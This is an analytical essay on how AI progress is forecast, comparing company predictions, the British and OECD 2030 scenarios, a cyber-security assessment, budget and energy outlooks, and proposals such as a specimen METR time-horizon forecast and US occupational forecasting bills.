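AI companies see their new models before outsiders do. In March 2026, before publicly announcing Mythos, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with a preview of the model than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, although Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat smaller. Outsiders making forecasts that month did not have this information.

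AI companies see their new models before outsiders do, which helps them make short-range forecasts. If the task time horizon doubles every four months, a company with a two-month lead sees a horizon about 40 percent longer than outsiders do. That lead hardly matters for a forecast about 2035.

Companies also know how much compute they plan to buy, which is the main input to a scaling law. Anthropic told the White House that by 2027, training a single leading model would require about five gigawatts of power. This forecast is better than the one about powerful AI because it has a number and a date, and because the company controls much of the outcome.

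But private knowledge doesn't guarantee accuracy. Amodei's prediction about code should have been easy to get right, because it covered only the next few months and his own company could measure the result. He still predicted the change too early, and even his statements about the present were too high. Someone who knows the latest results may see the most impressive teams and demonstrations first, and overlook how slowly everyone else is changing.

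Anthropic's newer forecasts rely more openly on a measured trend. In June 2026 the company wrote that tasks that take a skilled person days "could come into range this year", and tasks that take several weeks in 2027. From a 12-hour horizon in February 2026, doubling every four months gives about 68 hours by the end of the year and 540 by the end of 2027, or roughly eight working days and 14 working weeks. The forecast is therefore slightly cautious compared with the company's own trend. However, Anthropic again wrote only that this "could" happen, so the forecast would not be wrong if it didn't.

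### What companies have promised to forecast

Safety frameworks, which are AI companies' policies for handling dangerous abilities, mainly require the companies to test their models. Anthropic's framework has levels modelled on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model reaches level three if, for example, it would let an unskilled person do work on biological weapons that now requires a PhD in virology. The company must then add safeguards against misuse and theft. OpenAI's framework is similar. In August 2026, OpenAI moved work on its Astra model to more secure systems because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities.

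In both cases, evidence about an existing model triggers the safeguards. But safeguards take time to build, so a company also needs a forecast of what its next model will do. Amodei gave one in March 2025, when he said of level three, "We may actually hit that this year". Anthropic applied the level-three safeguards that May, because it could not rule out that its new model needed them. Under the October 2024 version of its policy, staff also had to make informal forecasts, covering a few months at most, of whether further training would raise a model's test results before the next round of tests.

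In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it would "register performance predictions across various capabilities before large model training begins", and hoped that other developers would do the same. It has more recently proposed that the law require companies to publicly track their progress towards AI that improves itself. Tracking would be valuable, but it records what has already happened, so a company could comply without making a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

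The GPT-4 report and OpenAI's announcement about the research intern come closest to a retrospective. The GPT-4 report compares its predictions with the results and includes the weak result on the easiest problems. Neither document resembles the regular evaluations by CBO or the OBR, which include every forecast of a given type. Without a full list of a company's forecasts, readers can't tell how selective it is being. If a company set ten targets, each with a 30 percent chance of success, it could expect to meet about three, and if it announced only those, it would appear to have met every target it set.

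A researcher at Redwood Research suggests that AI companies publish forecasts for the next 3 to 12 months with clear scoring rules, for example on which engineering tasks AI will do alone or how much it will speed up the company's engineers. Several of these forecasts could be scored before anyone can judge predictions about powerful AI. The researcher also worries that harsh criticism of failed predictions will discourage executives from making specific ones, and says he will praise those who do.

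## AI forecasts by governments

Governments need views of AI's future that do not come from the companies selling it. The British government and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, have each published detailed scenarios for 2030 without assigning them probabilities, but Britain's cyber-security agency attaches probabilities to its judgements. Budget offices and energy agencies rarely forecast AI itself, but they must make assumptions about its effects on economic output and electricity use.

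### The British scenarios

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises British ministers and officials, wrote its first AI scenarios in 2023, partly for the AI Safety Summit that November. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) is dated January 2024, but the government did not publish it until April 2025. GO-Science replaced it with *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) in June 2026.

GO-Science built the new scenarios from six uncertainties and scored each one from 1 to 5:

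- Capability: how fast AI improves, and where it matches or exceeds people.
- Distribution and model access: how many companies and countries lead, and who can use their systems.
- Security: whether AI stays under control, and how much harm malicious users do.
- Adoption: how widely people use AI, and how much they let it do alone.
- Labour displacement: whether AI mainly helps workers or replaces them.
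- Global cooperation: whether countries agree on standards or race each other.

GO-Science built its 2023 scenarios from five uncertainties. Taking the two extremes of each gave 32 combinations. GO-Science removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. A scenario's selection therefore doesn't indicate how likely it is.

The five current scenarios follow three capability paths:

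| Path | AI in 2030 | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Progress slows | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slow Burn, Open Frontier |
| Progress continues | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy |
| Progress takes off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Take-Off |

Scenarios on the same path can end very differently. In Augmented Growth, people still take part in most tasks, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, equally capable AI replaces so many office workers that unemployment rises to recession levels.

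GO-Science states that estimating the likelihood of each scenario is outside its scope, but some of its findings imply likelihoods. It expects a few large companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI towards 2030, whereas in its Open Frontier scenario many companies and countries compete at that level. GO-Science therefore seems to consider Open Frontier less likely than not, though by how much is unclear.

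Departments that use the scenarios also have to decide which ones matter. The Department of Health and Social Care assumed highly capable AI and worked only with Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. That is reasonable for testing how a health service copes under strain, but it gave the slow path no weight, and GO-Science had offered no estimate to check that choice against.

### What changed between the two editions

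The new edition includes a list of changes from the old one, which few companies provide for their forecasts. Four of the old scenarios have clear successors. The table compares their scores on the five uncertainties the two editions share:

| Old and new scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints → Slow Burn | 1 → 1 | 1 → 3 | 4 → 4 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 3 |
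| AI "Wild West" → Open Frontier | 3 → 1 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 3 | 2 → 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce → Transformation Economy | 4 → 3 | 1 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 3 → 5 | 1 → 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge → Take-Off | 5 → 5 | 1 → 2 | 4 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 2 → 1 |

GO-Science merged its old fifth scenario, Unpredictable Advanced AI, into Take-Off and added Augmented Growth to balance risks with opportunities. Ten of the 20 scores in the table changed. The official list includes only six of those changes, and it gives Slow Burn's new access score as 2, although the score in the scenario itself is 3.

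The scores also don't show the biggest revision. AI Disappoints and Slow Burn both have the lowest capability score, 1. But in AI Disappoints, the systems of 2030 struggle with complex reasoning and usually need close human supervision, while in Slow Burn they write nearly all code and outperform experts in software engineering. The score stayed at 1 because GO-Science measures capability relative to the present, so the bottom of the scale rose as AI improved. GO-Science did not rescale its old scores, whereas the OBR restates old forecasts when definitions change.

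GO-Science renamed the scenario Slow Burn because, it says, AI is now unlikely to disappoint conclusively, even if the highest capabilities take longer. The old version had an "AI bust" in 2025, in which investors fled and many start-ups failed. Outside funding for AI companies instead rose by more than 200 percent that year. The new version has a market correction in 2028. Both times, GO-Science placed the downturn about two years after it wrote the scenario.

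### The slowest path and the AI of late 2026

Slow Burn and Open Frontier share the slowest capability path, so together they set a floor for what officials should expect by 2030. AI systems had already reached much of it by late 2026:

| The slowest path's description of 2030 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Completes checkable tasks that take an experienced person days | Reached in tests |
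| Writes nearly all code | Close at some AI companies, far off elsewhere |
| Contributes to drug discovery | Reached |
| Speeds up AI research without fully automating it | Reached at one leading company |
| Has a basic ability to learn after release | Partly reached |
| Lets robots do repetitive tasks in controlled settings | Reached |
| Still needs people to step in from time to time | Still true |
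| Remains weak at open-ended tasks | Still true |
| Remains limited at producing novel insights | No longer true in mathematics |

The clearest evidence is on task length. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. This result comes from METR's tests, and Naam's comparison with company data suggests that real work is much harder than the tests. Kinniment and colleagues also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

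Whether the claim about code is true depends on whose code is counted. AI writes most of the code merged at Anthropic, but a much smaller share at most other organisations.

METR's study of Anthropic supports the claim about AI research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the study and interviewed about 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the doubled pace of improvement on well-defined tasks. However, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the team analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the team includes other companies' models. Full automation still looks some way off, as METR (2026) thought, with some uncertainty, that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

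Some of the predicted developments needed little further progress. By 2023, companies already had 67 AI-discovered molecules in clinical trials. Many chatbots can now recall earlier conversations, but GO-Science notes that they lack a natural way to keep learning from experience. In 2025, robots were already doing simple jobs in tightly controlled settings.

The limits in the scenario have held up best for work that requires judgement, such as METR's task of designing new AI evaluations. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, met the standard the group expects of its employees. Mathematics is the exception, because in September 2026 AI solved an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems.

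These results make the slowest path's account of AI capability hard to believe. GO-Science itself puts METR's time horizon at 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the horizon would reach about 106 hours by the end of 2027 and 348 hours, or nearly nine working weeks, by the end of 2028. But on the slowest path, progress slows only after 2028, and the tasks AI can do in 2030 still take a person only days. By this measure, a slowdown that late would leave AI on the middle path, where the tasks take a month or longer. Although GO-Science cautions that its paths rest on several kinds of evidence and do not simply extend one benchmark, the slowest path now requires software abilities to stop improving almost immediately.

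Slow Burn's account of the economy has proved more accurate. It describes patchy adoption and modest effects on growth. In 2026, only about one in four British firms used AI, and in those firms less than a third of employees used it. A government could reasonably plan for capable AI that spreads slowly, a combination that GO-Science mentions but does not develop as a scenario.

### The OECD's scenarios

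*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty et al., 2026), an OECD working paper published in February 2026, presents four scenarios. It combines a literature review, interviews with nine technical experts and standard foresight methods, such as mapping the forces that drive progress, and then extrapolates trends to make each scenario concrete. It uses information up to October 2025.

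The scenarios differ mainly in how AI's 50 percent time horizon grows:

| Scenario | Assumption | Software tasks, mid-2030 | Mathematics, mid-2030 | Using a computer, mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Horizon doubles once, then stops growing | 4 hours | 3 hours | 3 minutes |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30 percent longer | 2 days | 17 days | 3 hours |
| Progress Continues | Doubling time stays the same | 24 days | Over a month | Over a month |
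| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling is 10 percent faster | Over a month | Over a month | Over a month |

The days in this table are probably 24 hours long. Software tasks stood at about two hours in 2025 and doubled every seven months, which allows eight doublings by mid-2030:

2 hours × 2⁸ = 512 hours

That is 64 eight-hour working days, but only about 21 full 24-hour days, which is close to the OECD's figure of 24 days. If the OECD is counting full days, the two days in Progress Slows would mean 48 hours of expert work, slightly more than a working week. AI was close to that level by late 2026.

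Progress Stalls failed even sooner for software. It puts the 2030 time horizon at four hours, but METR had measured about five hours by late 2025, before the paper came out. Hobbs and colleagues point out that progress could continue to 2027 and then stop, so a plateau is still possible, but above the 2025 level.

They also scored AI on nine abilities, from language to robotics, on a scale where 5 is roughly human level. Systems from late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all of them. In the Progress Accelerates scenario, AI reaches 5 on everything except physical manipulation and robotic intelligence, where it reaches 4. Variants of each scenario allow for uneven progress, such as AI that does digital work very well but still handles objects poorly.

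Hobbs and colleagues assigned no probabilities, because they considered AI's future too uncertain. They did ask the nine experts what performance they expected in 2030, and the answers matched the scenarios Progress Slows and Progress Continues, though all nine considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. These expectations are the closest the paper comes to a forecast, and readers could have learned more if the experts had also given probabilities.

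The catalogue page for the OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* lists the paper as a contribution to the safety assessment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks that many governments support. Members of the *Safety Report*'s writing team also advised on the OECD paper, and Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *Safety Report*, was one of the nine experts.

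The British scenarios are not independent either. GO-Science lists Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, as an outside adviser, and its descriptions of AI in 2030 closely follow the OECD's wording. Britain's AI Security Institute helped with both projects. Agreement among the three publications is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups would be.

### Probabilities in a cyber-security assessment

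In May 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, which uses the British intelligence community's standard terms for probability. "Unlikely" means about 25 to 35 percent, a "realistic possibility" 40 to 50 percent, "highly likely" 80 to 90 percent and "almost certain" at least 95 percent.

The NCSC judged it almost certain that AI would make parts of hacking operations more effective and efficient. It thought advanced attacks automated from start to finish were unlikely before 2027. If defences failed to keep up, it saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable.

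The judgement about fully automated attacks is the most useful of these because events could prove it wrong. Soon after it was made, in 2025, Anthropic reported a Chinese espionage campaign in which AI had automated 80 to 90 percent of the work, as GO-Science notes. This came close to contradicting the NCSC's judgement, but people still did the rest. Even a fully automated attack would not by itself show that the agency was badly calibrated.

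A forecast can include a probability and still be too vague to test. The NCSC called it almost certain that AI would make parts of hacking more efficient, but it risked little because this would be hard to disprove. It also left the cause of some outcomes open, so if critical systems become more vulnerable, people could still disagree about whether defences had failed to keep up.

### AI in budget outlooks

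AI affects a budget projection mainly through productivity growth, on which much of the projected tax revenue depends. In June 2026 GO-Science expected AI to become the main source of Britain's continued productivity growth. In October the OBR left its medium-term productivity forecast unchanged. The two views are compatible if gains from AI only replace gains that used to come from elsewhere. They would be harder to reconcile in the Augmented Growth scenario, where the economy could grow by as much as a third over the 2030s, or about 2.9 percent a year. Unless the workforce also grew very quickly, productivity would have to grow around twice as fast as the 1.0 percent a year the OBR expects in the medium term.

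Higher productivity doesn't guarantee much more tax revenue. Suppose workers earn 60 of every 100 units of national income and pay 35 percent of it in tax, while owners of capital earn 40 and pay 20 percent. The government collects 29. If AI raises national income to 110, but workers' income falls to 50 and owners' income rises to 60, the government collects 17.5 from workers and 12 from owners, or 29.5 in total. Revenue grows by less than 2 percent although the economy grows by 10 percent, and the government may also have to spend more on unemployment benefits.

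In GO-Science's Transformation Economy, tax revenue from wages falls, welfare spending rises and much of the profit from AI goes to foreign companies. A budget office that added AI to its productivity forecast but changed nothing else would miss all three effects. Side cases that vary workers' share of income would be more informative than a single adjustment to growth.

### AI in energy outlooks

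Energy agencies forecast AI's effects by projecting how much electricity data centres will use. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the IEA estimated that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 percent of all electricity, and projected that they would use about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. Its cases for 2035 ranged from roughly 700 to 1,700 terawatt-hours. Hobbs and colleagues cite the IEA's estimate that data centres will account for 20 percent of the growth in advanced economies' electricity demand to 2030. In the 2025 edition of its outlook, the EIA projected that computing's share of the electricity used in American commercial buildings would rise from 8 percent in 2024 to 20 percent in 2050.

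The wide range for 2035 is appropriate, because small differences in growth rates compound. The power that developers use to train the largest models has grown 2.3-fold a year. Five more years at that rate would multiply it by 64. Hobbs and colleagues expect limits on power supply to begin slowing this growth around 2030. Training is only one use of data centres, so its growth rate is a poor guide to their total power demand.

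A forecast can also go wrong because its starting figure is wrong. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the internet already used about 8 percent of American electricity, and that the digital economy could need half the grid's output within a decade. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked the calculation and put the internet's share at about 1 percent. Huber and Mills had mainly overestimated current use, as the UN once did with Bhutan's population, and then projected fast growth from that estimate.

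That history is a reason to check the starting figures, but not to dismiss the current projections. The IEA starts from an estimate that data centres use 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, so their share would still be small even if it doubled by 2030. The projections could also be too low, as the IEA's solar projections were. The local effect matters more to planners than the world total, because a cluster of data centres can overload one region's grid while barely changing national demand.

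### Whether scenarios without probabilities can fail

Officials give several reasons for leaving probabilities out. GO-Science distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and argues that deep uncertainty "cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities". It uses scenarios to expose weak assumptions, and naming one future as the most likely might encourage departments to prepare only for that one. The scenarios also leave out any new action by the British government, so that departments can test policies against them. Any probability would therefore apply to a future without a government response, which nobody expects.

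These arguments work well for policies that help in every scenario, because a department can adopt such policies without knowing which scenario is most likely. In its first edition, GO-Science identified training in AI skills and stronger international cooperation as two such policies.

Other decisions depend on how likely each scenario is. Suppose a retraining programme costs £2 billion and saves £10 billion if AI displaces many workers, but saves nothing otherwise. It is worth the money only if the chance of mass displacement is above 20 percent. A minister given five scenarios without probabilities would have to guess that chance. Schneider raised the same problem with emissions scenarios.

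The claim that data cannot reduce deep uncertainty is also too strong. Within months, new measurements ruled out the possibility that AI would plateau at its 2025 level in software. They have not shown what AI will be able to do in 2030, but they have narrowed the range of possibilities.

Critics can also object that a set of scenarios like this is hard to prove wrong. GO-Science's scenarios range from slow progress to AI that outperforms experts at almost everything, and GO-Science says the real future will contain elements of each and could move from one to another. Almost any outcome in 2030 would therefore fit the set. The first edition's slowest scenario greatly underestimated AI, but the set as a whole was not proved wrong, because the other four assumed faster progress. By contrast, a forecaster who had given the slowest scenario a 40 percent chance would have had a poor result.

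Departments use the GO-Science scenarios as a common baseline, and a baseline that omits important outcomes or includes obsolete ones can lead to bad plans. The scenarios therefore need some test of whether they still fit the evidence, even though GO-Science could reply that they are a planning exercise it never meant to be scored for accuracy.

Dated thresholds would make scenarios testable without requiring probabilities. GO-Science tells departments to ask what they would need to measure to know which future they are moving towards, but doesn't suggest an answer. It could state the length of task AI can complete, the share of firms using AI and the unemployment rate that each scenario implies for every year to 2030. Officials could then drop a scenario once the evidence ruled it out. The OECD comes closest to this by giving task lengths for its scenarios, so readers can already tell that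 Progress Stalls has failed for software.

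## Which lessons carry over to AI

The argument for applying the older record to AI has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Official projections have failed in a few recurring ways. Forecasters kept an old assumption after the trend had changed, small errors in growth rates compounded, later policy changed the outcome, and forecasters with a stake in the result shaded their numbers.
2. AI forecasts share the conditions that caused those failures.
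3. AI forecasts will therefore fail in the same ways, unless forecasters design them differently.

The record supports the first premise well, but the second is only partly true.

### Testing the second premise

Some official projections, especially those of population, were accurate because what they projected changes slowly. AI capability can change very quickly, since a company can replace its best model within months, so the good record of population projections is no reason to trust a ten-year projection of AI capability. The use of AI changes more slowly, because data centres take years to build and only about one in four British firms used AI in 2026. That should make AI's effect on employment easier to forecast, which may be why the expert panel did better on jobs and GDP than on benchmarks.

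Compounding growth is the forecasting problem that carries over most fully to AI. After ten years, solar capacity that grows by 38 percent a year is 4.4 times as large as it would be at 19 percent. After only two years, a task time horizon that doubles every four months is 5.9 times as long as it would be if it doubled every seven.

Policy can change the outcome in AI too, but AI forecasts have no required baseline. CBO must assume current law, while AI forecasters choose their own assumptions about policy, often without stating them. The AI Futures Project does state that its dates assume companies and governments won't deliberately slow development. An alarming forecast could help cause such a slowdown, which would make the forecast as hard to evaluate as CBO's 2012 warning of a recession.

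Forecasters with a stake in the outcome are a bigger problem in AI than in budgeting, because outsiders often lack the data to prove a company wrong. However, self-interest doesn't explain all of the errors, since independent forecasters with little to gain have mostly underestimated progress on benchmarks.

The lessons therefore carry over only in part. Like official forecasters, AI forecasters will probably be slow to notice changes in trend and will give ranges that are too narrow. But the record of official projections does not show whether AI forecasts will be too high or too low, or by how much. CBO's projections of Medicare spending were off by an average of 14 percent in the eleventh year, which would be a very good result for a two-year forecast of AI time horizons.

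### Differences in both directions

AI forecasters can learn sooner than official forecasters whether they were right. CBO's evaluation had only 16 results for its eleventh-year spending projections, while Cotra found her forecast for the end of 2026 much too conservative about a month after making it. But many results from a single surge in AI progress provide little more evidence of a forecaster's accuracy than one result would.

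The other differences make AI harder to forecast. AI capability has no agreed unit like the dollars in a budget projection or the people in a population projection. The time horizon comes closest, but it depends on which tasks evaluators choose. When METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, according to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Over two years, the horizon would grow about 21-fold at the old rate and about 48-fold at the new one.

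Benchmarks also become less useful as AI systems improve. Most of the tasks behind METR's original measure took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so they reveal little about a system that can do 12-hour tasks. Other important evidence, such as the abilities of unreleased models, is often private.

AI may also speed up its own development. The nearest parallel in the older record is solar power, where higher output lowers costs and lower costs raise demand. Suppose the doubling time starts at seven months and each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The total time for all the doublings is then finite:

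7 + 6.3 + 5.67 + … = 7 / (1 − 0.9) = 70 months

Over two years the acceleration matters fairly little, because a 12-hour time horizon grows to about 190 hours instead of the 129 it would reach without it. Over five years the acceleration makes the result almost a thousand times as large. After 70 months the formula gives an infinite time horizon, which is impossible, so something would have to slow the growth before then. A forecaster unsure about this feedback can still publish a useful projection for two years ahead, but not for five.

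### Which practices are worth copying

Seven practices drawn from the record of long-range official projections could improve AI forecasts. Archiving old forecasts and comparing them with a naive benchmark have the strongest evidence relative to the effort they require.

Forecasts need a fixed, measurable quantity. Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 percent of code had a number and a deadline, but people still dispute whether it came true because he didn't say whose code he meant. A quantity that is easy to score may not be the one that matters, though. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written code changes that had passed a well-known software benchmark. Forecasters could add a second quantity, such as the share of changes that maintainers accept, rather than return to terms like "human-level",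 which would make the problem worse.

Archiving each edition of a projection requires few resources, and without archives nobody could have shown that the IEA kept projecting flat solar additions. In AI, the measurements need archiving too, because they can be revised. METR first estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours (AIGazine, *Claude Opus 4.6 Sets New AI Task Time Horizon Record*), but its later estimate was about 12. A forecast of 14.5 hours would have matched the first estimate but been about 21 percent above the later one. The main risk of a permanent record is that forecasters protect themselves with words like "could". Committing in advance to publish specific numbers on set dates would make that harder.

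The case for a naive benchmark is strong in AI. Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament did no better than a continuation of the current trend, and extending METR's trend has beaten most expert judgement so far. But the benchmark depends on the choice of trend. *METR Time Horizons*, another LessWrong post, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold under METR's old estimate, and notes that the first sign of faster growth was based on six data points. An evaluator who picks the trend after the outcome is known can make almost any forecaster look good or bad. It is safer to name two rules in advance, such as "no change" and the average growth rate over the whole record.

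Basing forecast intervals on past errors is the hardest practice to carry over to AI. Nine independent errors are enough for an 80 percent interval, but AI forecasts since 2019 have provided only one or two independent tests. With two past errors, the next one has a one in three chance of falling between them. For now, forecasters have to set their intervals by judgement, and they should say so.

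Stated policy assumptions help evaluators separate errors caused by bad analysis from those caused by later policy decisions, as CBO did in its accounts of the surplus it projected in 2001. They also give forecasters an excuse, because someone who assumes "no major regulation" can blame a miss on almost any new rule. Forecasters can limit this by listing the events that would break the assumption, such as a legal limit on training compute. Evaluators should still publish the raw error beside any error adjusted for policy changes.

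Scheduled retrospectives have improved official projections less than one might expect. The OBR regularly reviewed its forecasts, yet for most of a decade it kept predicting a recovery in productivity that did not come. The reviews mainly help users, who learn how far to trust the next forecast. They may help AI forecasters improve more, because AI forecasters find out sooner whether they were right. Jacob Steinhardt studied how badly the first forecasts he commissioned had missed, then made well-calibrated forecasts for the following year, but that is only one case.

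The last practice is to separate forecasters from policymakers. EU governments with independent fiscal councils made less optimistic and more accurate forecasts. AI forecasters also need to be independent of AI companies, but outsiders usually know less about unreleased models. METR's assessment of Anthropic was a compromise. Outsiders examined internal evidence but could publish only a redacted account.

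### A specimen projection

These practices can be applied to METR's time horizon. From 12 hours in February 2026, the two doubling times give these results for February 2028:

- Doubling every seven months: 12 × 2^(24/7) ≈ 129 hours
- Doubling every four months: 12 × 2^(24/4) = 768 hours

If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, it would reach 129 hours, or about three 40-hour weeks of skilled work, in about February 2028. If it doubles every four months, it would reach about 19 weeks by then. The disagreement looks smaller when expressed as a date, because with four-month doublings AI would reach 129 hours in about April 2027, ten months earlier than with seven-month doublings.

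The range from 129 to 768 hours has no stated probability, so it is not a prediction interval. The forecaster has to add a probability to publish an honest forecast. *METR Time Horizons* suggests that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizable share of companies' compute. Doubling every four months for a year and then every seven months for a year gives 315 hours, a reasonable central figure.

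The starting point is almost as uncertain as the growth rate. METR's 95 percent interval for the 12-hour estimate runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 0.93 doublings. If the forecaster judges that the two doubling times mark an 80 percent interval for growth, that adds a standard deviation of 1.00 doublings. Assuming the two errors are independent:

combined standard deviation = √(0.93² + 1.00²) ≈ 1.37 doublings

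An 80 percent interval is 1.28 times that on either side, or 1.75 doublings, and runs from about 94 to 1,060 hours. The published forecast could look like this:

| Item | Specimen entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Longest 50 percent time horizon that METR has published for any AI system by the end of February 2028 |
| Central forecast | 315 hours |
| 80 percent interval | 90 to 1,100 hours, set partly by judgement |
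| Naive benchmarks | 12 hours (no change) and 129 hours (doubling every seven months) |
| Policy assumption | No law or agreement limits training or delays releases by more than six months |
| Change of tasks | The evaluator tests the February 2026 model on the new tasks and rescales the forecast |
| Left out | Performance in ordinary jobs, which is probably much worse |
| Reviews | February 2027 and February 2028, with raw errors |

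The forecaster should also say plainly that AI might have a 50% success rate on software tasks of anywhere from about two weeks to half a year. That range is wide but still useful. It implies only about a one in ten chance that AI will fail most two-week software tasks in 2028, so a plan that depends on those failures is unlikely to be safe.

An early check does not settle which doubling time is right. By late 2026, METR's tests suggested that the best models could finish tasks of about 40 hours, or a working week. That is close to the middle of the two projections for November, which are 29 hours under the seven-month rule and 57 under the four-month rule. The comparison is also rough because METR had added much longer tasks by then.

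### Proposals for public AI forecasting

The most detailed proposal for public forecasts is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The main forecasts it would require are of employment. The Labor Department would list at least 15 occupations for closer study. Every year the Bureau of Labor Statistics, or another body the department chose, would forecast employment in each occupation two, four and eight years ahead.

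Each forecast would normally be a range from the 20th to the 80th percentile. The forecaster would publish its data, assumptions and at least one benchmark forecast, such as a trend extrapolation or a language model's answer. The department would score the forecasts within 120 days of the outcome data's release, using a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters do best by stating their true beliefs. It would also test the forecasts' calibration and keep everything in a public archive. The draft authorises $18 million for this work through 2030.

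A further $6 million would pay for a forecasting prize run by the National Science Foundation. Contestants would answer short-range questions on subjects such as benchmark scores, firms' use of AI and employment in particular occupations, and the foundation would score their answers at least every six months. The prize would reward good explanations as well as accuracy. Other sections would fund new benchmarks, with instructions to avoid tests on which AI systems would soon reach the maximum score, and have a federal AI centre monitor progress towards "key milestones".

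The employment programme includes most of the seven practices, but it has several weaknesses:

- The duty to forecast ends after five years and the duty to score after ten. If the department used all the time allowed, the first forecasts would appear about 14 months after enactment and the second a year later. The second set of eight-year forecasts would come due after the duty to score had ended, so the department would have to score at most one set.
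- The forecaster chooses its own benchmark, and could choose an easy one.
- The forecasts exclude recessions, wars and pandemics unrelated to AI, and the department would try to adjust the scores for them. It would be hard to classify a recession that followed a collapse in AI investment.
- The labor secretary would choose the forecaster and publish the scores. Even the Bureau of Labor Statistics is not safe from pressure, since President Trump dismissed its commissioner in August 2025 after a weak jobs report.

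The scores would also provide less evidence than 15 independent scores. Well-calibrated ranges would contain about nine of the 15 outcomes on average, but if AI spread faster than expected, most of the forecasts could miss together.

The proposal has made little progress. Obernolte and Trahan released the draft on 4 June to gather comments before formally introducing a bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). Most of the controversy was about a different provision, a three-year block on state laws, as described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

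In July Obernolte introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, drawn from the draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The summary in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) covers audits, incident reports and risk assessments but does not mention forecasts. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

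The U.S. Senate's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* also calls for occupational forecasts with prediction intervals. The details in PolicyRisk's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* match those in the House draft, including the 15 occupations and the $18 million. The Senate referred the bill to committee in December 2025, according to BillTrack50, and its sponsors were still seeking support at a hearing in late July 2026. There is no sign that either chamber has voted on the forecasts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has started to classify exposure to AI, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026).

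### Planning without forecasts

Some researchers would rather prepare for many futures than try to predict one. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, describes a method for this called robust decision making. Analysts start with a proposed policy and test it on a computer against a large number of possible futures. They look for the conditions under which it fails, then revise it to do tolerably well in as many futures as possible. They don't need to agree first on how likely each future is.

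A common way to compare policies is by regret, which is a policy's cost minus the lowest cost available in the same future. Take again the £2 billion retraining programme that saves £10 billion if AI displaces many workers. A third option is to start a small programme and expand it only if job losses pass a set level:

| Policy | Cost if many workers lose jobs (£ billion) | Cost if few do (£ billion) | Largest regret (£ billion) |
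|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Full programme now | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Small programme that can expand | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The small programme has the lowest maximum regret. It also has the lowest expected cost if the chance of mass displacement is anywhere between 7 and 50 percent, so a minister would need only a very rough forecast to choose it.

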